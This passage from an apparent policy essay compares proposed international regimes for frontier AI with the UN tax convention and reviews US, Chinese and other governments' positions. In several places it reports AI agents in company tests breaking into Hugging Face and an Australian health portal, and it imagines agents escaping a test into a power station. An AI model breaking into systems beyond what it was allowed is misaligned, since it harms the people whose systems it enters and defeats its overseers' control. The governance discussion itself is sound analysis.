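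### The UN tax convention

The minimum tax does little for a country that wants to tax a foreign company's sales to its people but hosts none of the company's reported profits. Many developing countries had hoped to gain that right, but the part of the 2021 deal that offered a version of it stalled. They also objected to how the OECD made its rules. The Inclusive Framework formally gives members equal status, but it works by consensus, and a poor country with few tax officials has trouble following hundreds of pages of technical drafts.

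African governments therefore took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted terms for negotiating a tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Two additional agreements, or protocols, are meant to accompany the convention, one on taxing services sold across borders and the other on tax disputes.

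Delegates discussed the first full draft in New York in August 2026. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) describes disagreements over almost every important point, starting with which countries should have the right to tax a company's profits. OECD countries wanted the convention to recognise existing agreements on sharing tax information. Kenya objected that many UN members had taken no part in writing them.

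The two sides also differed over arbitration. Many OECD countries wanted the protocol on disputes to offer binding arbitration because they think it pushes governments to settle. The African Group opposed including it even as an option, partly to protect tax sovereignty. African governments are asking for a stronger international regime while guarding their legal freedom as carefully as the United States does. These aims are compatible, since a government can want the power to tax foreign companies and still distrust arbitrators who might take that power away.

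If the negotiators cannot reach consensus on a protocol, a majority can adopt it. Some European delegates responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions would apply to their existing tax treaties. As with the New International Economic Order, developing countries have the votes to adopt an agreement but cannot bind rich countries to it. A convention that the home countries of most multinationals refuse to ratify would probably raise little money. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) estimates that governments could collect an extra $500 billion a year by taxing multinationals where they do business, but only if countries changed their rules to match.

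The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to last two weeks. Negotiators are supposed to present a finished convention and both protocols to the General Assembly at the session beginning in September 2027.

### Did states gain control?

Governments had lost part of their control over corporate tax before 2021, and they could have recovered some of it alone. The American tax on foreign profits shows that a large state can set a minimum tax for its own companies without an international agreement. But a company can escape such a tax by moving its headquarters, and a country that is home to few multinationals gains little from one.

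First-year evidence suggests that the minimum tax has restored some of this control. States that host reported profits have gained the most revenue, while gains for states that lost those profits depend on companies changing their behaviour. The loss of sovereignty looks small because no government has to adopt the tax, but it is larger for low-tax states and for parliaments. The Inclusive Framework can issue new guidance on how to read the rules after a parliament has passed them, which is how it introduced the American exemption. Raustiala's worry about institutions that keep making rules behind closed doors applies to this regime more than to most.

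Nearly all states had a formal say in the rules, but a few decided the most important change. The United States, which has the most large multinationals, rejected the deal and then accepted a version that exempted its companies from much of it. The G7 agreed on this exemption six months before the other members of the Inclusive Framework approved it. Developing countries did secure the host state's right to collect the tax first, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) presents as a protection for them in particular.

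Adopting the minimum tax is weak evidence that a government approves of it, because a government that dislikes the tax still loses money by refusing to collect it. The decision to keep negotiating at the UN is better evidence of what governments think of the tax. Kenya, for example, collects the top-up while pressing at the UN talks in Nairobi for rules it helped to write.

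## What a frontier AI regime would give states and take from them

Governments that negotiate over corporate tax want to recover a power they once had, but most of them have never had much control over frontier AI. No treaty yet limits how companies develop it, so one can apply the new-sovereignty argument only to proposals, which differ greatly in how much legal freedom a member state would give up.

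### How much control states have lost

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills.

AI agents also entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI paused training its latest models and said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards, so the company itself decided when to stop and when to restart.

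The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence of lost sovereignty than it looks. One American company's agents attacked another American company, and the United States had authority over both. The American government could therefore regulate such tests without a treaty. The Medicare case is closer to what the new-sovereignty argument needs. Australia is home to none of the leading developers, so its government can secure the portal and prosecute intruders, but it cannot inspect the foreign laboratories where companies train and test the most capable agents. (Criminals and foreign spies were breaking into government systems long before this, so AI has added to an existing loss of control.)

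States that rely on foreign computing are also exposed to other countries' wars. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The stated reason was that the computers supported one side's military operations, but the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

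Even the leading states cannot control the pace of AI development alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The two countries thus have considerable control over their own companies but little over each other's, and most other states have little control over either country's companies.

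### Certifying national rules

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the design that changes least about how states govern. Each government would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than individual companies, as meeting international standards. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.

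Such bodies can start small. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force began in the G7 and now has 40 members.

A government that wanted lax AI rules could still have them, but import bans would hurt its exporters. The global minimum tax works in a similar way, but it is easier to enforce because tax officials can calculate an effective tax rate from company accounts. A customs officer can hardly tell whether an engineer designed a machine part with a model from an uncertified country. The exporting state might also complain to the WTO, though the WTO's ruling on shrimp and sea turtles suggests that a carefully written ban could qualify for an exception.

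A small state would keep its own regulators and gain some assurance about AI from certified countries. A group of large importers could start the regime without the United States or China, but American and Chinese developers would change their behaviour only if they or their customers needed those markets. Certification would also cover only civilian AI. It could have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a commercial company was testing them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues, one of whom led the certification proposal, do not think certification could stop a military race.

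### Inspectors who can withhold chips

Belfield (2024) goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing an international agency that would monitor the companies and data centres themselves. Like the IAEA, the agency would set safeguards, check compliance and help members use the technology. A separate agreement would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply.

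The threat is credible because few companies can make these chips. Belfield notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state could not easily stockpile chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restriction would cover only about one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect ordinary computers and phones.

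Members would mainly give up privacy in their largest data centres. Belfield would begin with remote checks that reveal whether a chip is busy but not what it is calculating, and add inspections later. In return, members would get chips, training and earlier warning of dangerous development elsewhere.

A country that can already buy chips, though, would gain nothing from being promised access to them. It would be accepting inspection to keep what it had, much like state C in the earlier example. A country under American export controls would be better off, since compliance would give it a way to get the controls lifted. Belfield uses this to defend the plan against the charge that it is hostile to China. Yet he expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. Members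 would then gain more control over one another's AI but not over China's.

### One developer for everyone

Under an international monopoly, a single organisation would develop frontier AI and nobody else could. Emery‑Xu and colleagues take the idea from the report behind the Baruch Plan, and its attraction, as in 1946, is that it makes inspection easier. Allowing states to train some models but not others would require inspectors to examine what each data centre is doing. Under a monopoly, they would mostly need to know where the chips are, because only the organisation could have enough to train a frontier model. The organisation might therefore control the supply of advanced chips and track where they go.

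Members would give up the right to build frontier AI. Most could not afford to use this right, so it is worth about as much to them as the freedom to produce ozone-destroying chemicals is to a small country. In return, they would get a share of the benefits, an end to the race, and perhaps a vote. But a state or group of states that captured the organisation could exclude everyone else, and Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect developing countries to hesitate to trust rich ones with so much power.

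They suggest two protections. The computers could block any large training run until each major power had entered its own digital key. The organisation could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them if it lost trust. Both would reassure the United States and China much more than Kenya, which would have neither a key nor the missiles to destroy a data centre.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider a non-proliferation regime that leaves the leading states largely free the most feasible option, and they don't claim that a monopoly is the best one. They add that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that other great powers would give up trying to catch them. That would be a monopoly without universal consent, and China would probably see it as a threat.

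### Binding rules for extreme risks only

Stauffacher wants to leave states as free as possible. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and left most other banking rules to each country. He would treat AI the same way. Binding rules would cover loss of human control over the most advanced systems and misuse of those systems for biological, cyber or military harm. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing and reporting incidents, and would decide everything else for themselves, including industrial policy and rules on content and data.

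The binding rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) that also showed capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a lower level of training computation, 10²⁵ FLOP, so Stauffacher's rules would cover fewer models. He argues that no country's development suffers much from promising to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's.

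This is the new-sovereignty argument in its most modest form, and a state with no frontier developer would indeed give up almost nothing. But Stauffacher is more precise about which models the rules would cover than about what their developers would have to do, and a state gives up far more by letting foreigners stop a training run than by requiring developers to report test results. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because the international banking standards are not legally binding. Governments agreed to write them into national law, and many large economies had such banks of their own, whereas only a few countries have frontier AI companies.

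Stauffacher thinks most states will refuse binding rules unless they also get access to the technology, and he warns against repeating the nuclear treaty's unfulfilled promises. Rich countries would fund regional computing centres and help others adapt open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, to local languages and needs. Some of this could happen without the leading states, and Switzerland has already released a fully open model, Apertus. But protection from extreme risks would require the leading states to take part.

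### A ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Their treaty would forbid the development of superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

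Members could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The largest run allowed would use a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by Belfield's figure. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

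An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. States that defied it would face export controls and sanctions, and members could eventually disrupt their projects by other means. They could thus destroy data centres in a country that never signed, a far greater loss of sovereignty than anything in the nuclear treaty's text.

The case for such severity depends on how large the danger is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. If they are roughly right, a government that cannot prevent that outcome has lost control over its people's survival, and it would be worth giving up almost any legal freedom to regain it. A government that considers the risk negligible would expect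 to give up medicines, growth and military advantages and get very little in return. Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of these sacrifices, including the American lead, and concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

### The exchanges compared

| Design | What a member gives up | What it gets | Does the gain depend on the leading states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certification of national rules** | Freedom to keep laxer rules without losing trade | Access to members' markets, its own regulators, some safety from certified countries' AI | Partly. Large importers could start it, but safety from American and Chinese AI requires those states to take part or need the markets |
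| **Inspectorate with chip controls** | Privacy in large data centres, freedom to resell advanced chips | Chips, technical help, earlier warning | Yes. It needs the United States and the chip-making states, and gives no assurance about China if China stays out |
| **International monopoly** | The right to build frontier AI, control over advanced chips | A share of the benefits, an end to the race, perhaps a vote | Almost entirely |
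| **Binding rules for extreme risks** | Freedom to develop the very largest models on its own terms | Safety from extreme risks, access to open models and shared computing | Yes for safety, partly for access |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Large training runs, unmonitored chips, some research | Safety from superintelligence, continued use of existing AI | Yes, on both the United States and China |

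States without a frontier developer have the most to gain and usually the least to give up. But they cannot create the safety they want themselves, because it requires limits on other countries' companies. The leading states, like state A in the earlier example, would want compensation for accepting strict rules. Unlike state A, they would gain protection from each other. Whether that is enough depends partly on how well each could check whether the others were keeping their promises.

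### What inspectors would see

A government has to let inspectors see enough to trust the result, but not so much that they learn how to copy a model or attack a network. This is harder than counting missiles because a country's methods of breaking into computers, unlike its missiles, may stop working once a rival knows about them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues write that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Companies also have secrets to protect, and Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason.

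Remote checks on chips could reduce the problem, but each side would have to understand the checking device well enough to trust it, and that knowledge could also help it tamper with the device. Simple rules are easier to verify. Inspectors can tell whether a building contains too many chips without reading any code, but to check compliance with a rule that permits medical models and forbids military ones, they would have to examine the models.

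To protect its members, a regime must also detect and stop violations quickly. Suppose inspectors need three months to discover a forbidden project and other states need two more to stop it. If the project takes four months, members will learn about it too late to stop it. North Korea's case showed that a regime can detect a violation without reversing it, and a powerful AI system might leave states less time to respond.

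Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Major powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once missile defence began to look workable. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, but its members could fight without poison gas. States that expect AI to decide future wars may see no substitute for it.

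### Rules that go out of date

All the designs that rely on computing power have another weakness, which is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need about 10²⁵ in two years and less than 10²⁴ within five. A state could then build a model that today's rules treat as extremely risky without exceeding even the limit in the proposed ban.

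Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced about two years' worth of savings at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that distributed training, which spreads the work over many sites, could make verification much harder.

Both of the obvious responses would limit states' sovereignty further. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that makes training cheaper, because otherwise inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Stauffacher would have the UN's scientific panel on AI review the threshold at regular intervals. Regular review is sensible, but a government that accepted a rule for a handful of giant models might later find that the rule covered its universities. Jackson's concern about treaty bodies that develop new obligations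 would apply to any panel whose revisions took effect without members' consent. If every revision needed consent, the threshold could be out of date before members agreed.

### Who would stay ahead

The nuclear treaty fixed a list of five privileged states, and Belfield accepts that critics could say something similar about his chip agreement. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips and could resent new conditions on their purchases. His rules would let any state that complied in full join. But that state would still need enormous amounts of money and electricity to train a frontier model, so it would remain about as far behind as before, even under equal rules.

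Limits on everyone would have nearly the opposite effect, because others could catch up if the leaders had to stop at a fixed amount of computing. This makes a cap fairer but gives the leaders a strong reason to refuse one. Emery‑Xu and colleagues therefore think verified limits would be easiest to agree on before any country has a large lead. They also warn that if a cap worked and kept many countries just short of a breakthrough, more of them would be tempted to cheat.

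A treaty can lock in unequal formal power even if it does not lock in unequal capability. Under the proposed ban, two states could initially control the executive council, while every member gave up the same right to build. The council could admit other states later, but it would not have to share power equally. A state without a seat would be safer if the treaty worked, but it would have little say in what counted as dangerous research or when to lift the ban.

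### A state too far ahead to restrain

A treaty works only while its members can punish a state that breaks it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what would happen if the United States got so far ahead in AI that other members could no longer punish it. The United States might then have what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field indefinitely. The paper calls it "trampling" when a state uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest do not know whether the advantage is possible, since the United States would still have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. But a rival might attack first if it feared the United States was about to gain one.

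The United States could try to show in advance that it would respect other states' sovereignty. A promise would prove little, even if the government spent money to show its sincerity, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding an attack and would spend the same amount. For the promise to be credible, the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed the gains from domination, and a country enriched by advanced AI might find today's largest penalties trivial. A sincere government could also change its mind or lose an election.

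Patell and Guest go through several ways of making the commitment more credible:

- Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. But they cannot yet make models follow such instructions reliably, and a rival could not be sure that there was no secret model without them.
- Special hardware could prevent models from having certain dangerous capabilities. It may take several years to develop, and a model that knew nothing about weapons could still speed up research that led to them.
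- Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and more say over a first strike. The wording would need care. A bill from 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI attack might do neither.
- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone, unless the United States captured them first.

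The last idea would be more convincing than a speech because it would give another state real power over the United States. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they are not sure it should. They are more hopeful about a situation in which rivals doubt that the United States could or would dominate them, since modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

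But preventing a war does not require protecting every state's sovereignty. The United States would have much more reason to reassure China, which could attack it, than Australia or Kenya, which could not. Those countries would be better protected by a regime that stopped any state from getting so far ahead, but that regime would have to be in place while the leading states could still lose something by refusing to join.

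## How the United States and China regard a frontier AI regime

Most countries can be protected from frontier AI built elsewhere only if the United States and China agree to limits on their own developers. American officials publicly reject any international body that could impose such limits. Chinese officials call for global governance but have not clearly said that it could bind Chinese companies.

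### What American officials object to

On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence" (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his rejection extends beyond the smarter-than-human systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

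Kratsios and his colleagues have several objections, which would need different answers. Their sovereignty objection is that Americans should live under laws made by their own representatives. Kratsios told other governments to legislate for their own people in the same way, according to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). The sovereignty objection is also the new sovereigntists' position, and it would apply even to a regime that did no harm to American companies.

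A second complaint is about innovation. At a summit in India earlier in 2026, Kratsios said that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" (Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). The same criticism would apply to a heavy-handed American agency, so it has little to do with sovereignty.

President Trump talks more about competition. He told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

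The United States also distrusts the UN. Kratsios accepted that governments could discuss AI there but warned against any "drift towards global governance". This position would not rule out a bilateral deal with China.

Competition with China seems to explain more of the US government's actions than concern for sovereignty does. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The rules cover American technology, but they restrict the services that data centres in third countries may offer, which fits poorly with advice that every country should make its own rules.

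That advice is also much more useful to the United States, which can regulate OpenAI, than to countries like Australia, which cannot inspect American laboratories.

In a speech in India, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people, and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. He meant sovereignty as effective control, and he is probably right that few countries could build everything themselves. But a country that buys its AI technology from abroad depends on its supplier. In the same speech he criticised the Biden administration for export rules that had put partners such as India in a "second tier", and a later administration could bring those rules back.

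### The White House Accord

The federal government's main agreement with developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press reported that Trump presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves.

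The accord does not limit the United States' legal freedom. It might still make everyone a little safer, because an auditor who finds a badly secured test protects foreigners as well as Americans. But foreign governments had no part in it and cannot complain to anyone if a company ignores it.

Trump acknowledges some danger. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that "we have to watch it" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Some members of Congress want much stronger action. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called that month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

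### China's idea of global governance

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and treats talks with the United States as a supplement (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

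China's official texts support cooperation but say little about enforcement. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025, calls for shared safety standards, risk assessment and help for developing countries, and lists respect for national sovereignty as a principle. A 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, by which China mainly means American export controls. President Xi Jinping returned to the point in July 2026, when he spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)).

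China's older doctrine of sovereignty in cyberspace, which Xi set out at an internet conference in 2015, lies behind this. Under the doctrine, each country may choose how to develop and regulate its own internet, and all may take part as equals in governing the network internationally. The government uses the right to choose to defend censorship at home. Applied to AI, that right gives every state grounds to refuse inspections, while the principle of equal participation gives it a seat at the negotiations.

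Kratsios and Xi are closer than their speeches suggest, because both think that a state should regulate its own companies. Kratsios concludes that there should be no global institution, while Xi concludes that there should be one that respects each state's right to regulate.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has already founded an institution of this kind. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters there (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa, according to the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. The United States, Japan, India and the members of the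 European Union are not on the list.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. But the founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. He said the next day that every nation "needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Still, China wants the UN to be the main channel, yet it has created a smaller body in which it will be by far the strongest member.

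WAICO could benefit countries such as Kenya and Ethiopia, and they give up very little by belonging to it. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and membership may give them some say in technical standards. But China is the only founder with frontier AI companies, and the aims reported by Xinhua, to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", would not by themselves require those companies to do anything. Members could therefore gain skills and influence without gaining any protection from dangerous models.

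### Would China bind its own developers?

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow content rules, and many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government is evidently willing to control developers, but it is unclear whether it would share that control with foreigners.

China's behaviour in earlier talks was discouraging. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes this account to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In November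 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but they created no way to verify compliance.

There were signs in 2026 that China might go further. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, spoke to people involved in the talks and listed what the two governments could do next (玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). They would agree on what counts as a serious risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. A duty with a deadline and a penalty would significantly limit each government's sovereignty. However, the list was commentary, not an official proposal, and the duty would be to tell the other government about an incident, not to let it stop a training run.

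China also did not join a call on AI that a group of national leaders issued in September 2026. This is weak evidence of its views, since it prefers to work through the UN or bodies it helped to found. On the public evidence, China supports institutions that set standards, share information and spread technology, but has not endorsed any that could inspect or restrict its own developers.

### The incident channel

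The United States and China revived their talks in 2026 because officials in both capitals feared that Mythos, a model the American company Anthropic introduced that spring, could break into banks, hospitals and government databases. By May the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in continuing Biden's talks, was discussing an emergency channel with China.

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first formal exchange in New York on 20 September, as part of their trade negotiations. The United States proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026)). Days later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange in November. The two governments used different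 names for the technology but otherwise described the outcome in similar terms (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and entered the computers of a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack. A prompt and believable warning from Washington could stop them from retaliating. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need a threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the warning channel.

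Much of this was missing two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel was not yet operating, people familiar with the discussions told Reuters before the leaders met again (tothemaonline's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*), and communication still depended largely on direct contacts between senior officials.

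Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action and AI should not launch one by itself. Such an agreement would be the most important result of the talks, but it does not appear in any written statement. According to the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The dialogue between officials was due to resume on 27 November (聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but it is not clear whether that round went ahead.

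The channel is a small but good exchange for both countries under the new-sovereignty argument. Each would learn about dangers it cannot observe and give up only some secrecy. Australia and Kenya would get no warning because they are not part of the channel.

### Why a leader may see only costs

Like state A in the earlier example, a country that is ahead and expects to stay ahead does best when no country is bound by rules. American officials go further and treat the lead itself as what keeps the United States safe. If they are right, a rule that slows both countries equally would make the United States less safe, even if it works well.

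Three developments might change their minds. One is proof that China was holding back. But if China stopped unconditionally, the United States would have even less reason to accept limits, because it could pull further ahead at no risk. Chinese restraint would help only if China made it conditional on American restraint and let inspectors confirm it. Even then, it would answer only the objection about competition, not the one about self-government.

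If China overtook the United States, American officials might also become more open to a cap, but China would then have the leader's reasons to refuse one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks with China, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A rough balance seems more promising, as Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue. The Baruch Plan failed while only the United States had the bomb, but the two superpowers agreed on the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972, when neither was clearly ahead.

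Waiting could also weaken a regime that relied on the threat to withhold chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. He thinks China is many years behind, but once it catches up, that threat will no longer persuade it to accept inspectors.

The third possibility is a serious accident at home. The United States has already had a minor one. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the government got a voluntary accord and the outline of a hotline, neither of which limits what a developer may build.

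### The case for private governance

The best argument against a global regulator does not depend on the need to beat China. Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed an alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license and supervise private bodies, which would set safety standards and certify the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models.

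Ball was writing about American law, but much of his reasoning also counts against a treaty. Nobody yet knows which rules make frontier AI safe. Private standard-setters could try different approaches and revise their rules quickly. A treaty would fix one approach when governments knew least, and many states would have to agree to any change. The limits on computing discussed earlier could be out of date within a few years. A global body strong enough to enforce its rules would also be dangerous if the wrong people ran it, because nobody could move beyond its reach.

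This argument is strong against detailed international rules but weaker against a treaty that sets a few goals and leaves the methods to each country. Private bodies paid by developers may also compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, so their reliability depends a good deal on how well the government supervises them. American certification would not restrain a careless laboratory in China. Governments could agree to recognise each other's certified developers, but that would be close to the certification regime Trager and colleagues proposed.

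### Waiting for a crisis

Some supporters of a regime accept that neither the United States nor China wants one now, but expect a crisis to make one possible. The events of 2026 give them some encouragement. In May an expert at a Washington research centre saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, but by the end of September the two presidents had agreed to hold them.

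Nuclear power has a longer record. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American electricity companies founded a private body to inspect one another's reactors, an approach Ball might have advised. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on notifying other countries early of an accident. International inspectors did not gain the power to shut down a dangerous reactor after either accident.

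A crisis is therefore more likely to produce warnings and inspections than shared control, unless it is far worse than anything so far. A crisis could also push the two countries apart. If American AI agents shut down a Chinese hospital, Xi might conclude that he needed an inspectorate, or better agents of his own. The incident channel could affect which he chose, so it would be useful to have it working before a crisis.

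## How other governments regard a frontier AI regime

Two days before Kratsios spoke to the Security Council, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for much of what he rejected. Most governments that signed it could not restrain a frontier developer on their own, so the new-sovereignty argument should be more persuasive to them than to the United States or China.

### The September call

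The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 21 September. It makes three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These would include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
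3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

The official list of signatories at the launch has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Press counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries and the Commission, while DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* gives 22 states. Countries that did not sign included the United States,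 China, Britain, France, Japan and India (The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026)). Others can still join.

The founders have left the form of the institution open. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). According to DCNews, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would also prefer such a body, inside the UN, but does not want anyone to reject the idea just because it carries the UN's name. Støre finds the G7 and G20 more focused. Canada's Mark Carney has suggested a global body for "technological stability" (Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*). An agency with inspectors would limit sovereignty far more than a forum that compares standards, so the signatories have not yet agreed to any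 particular limit on their sovereignty.

### The reasons leaders gave

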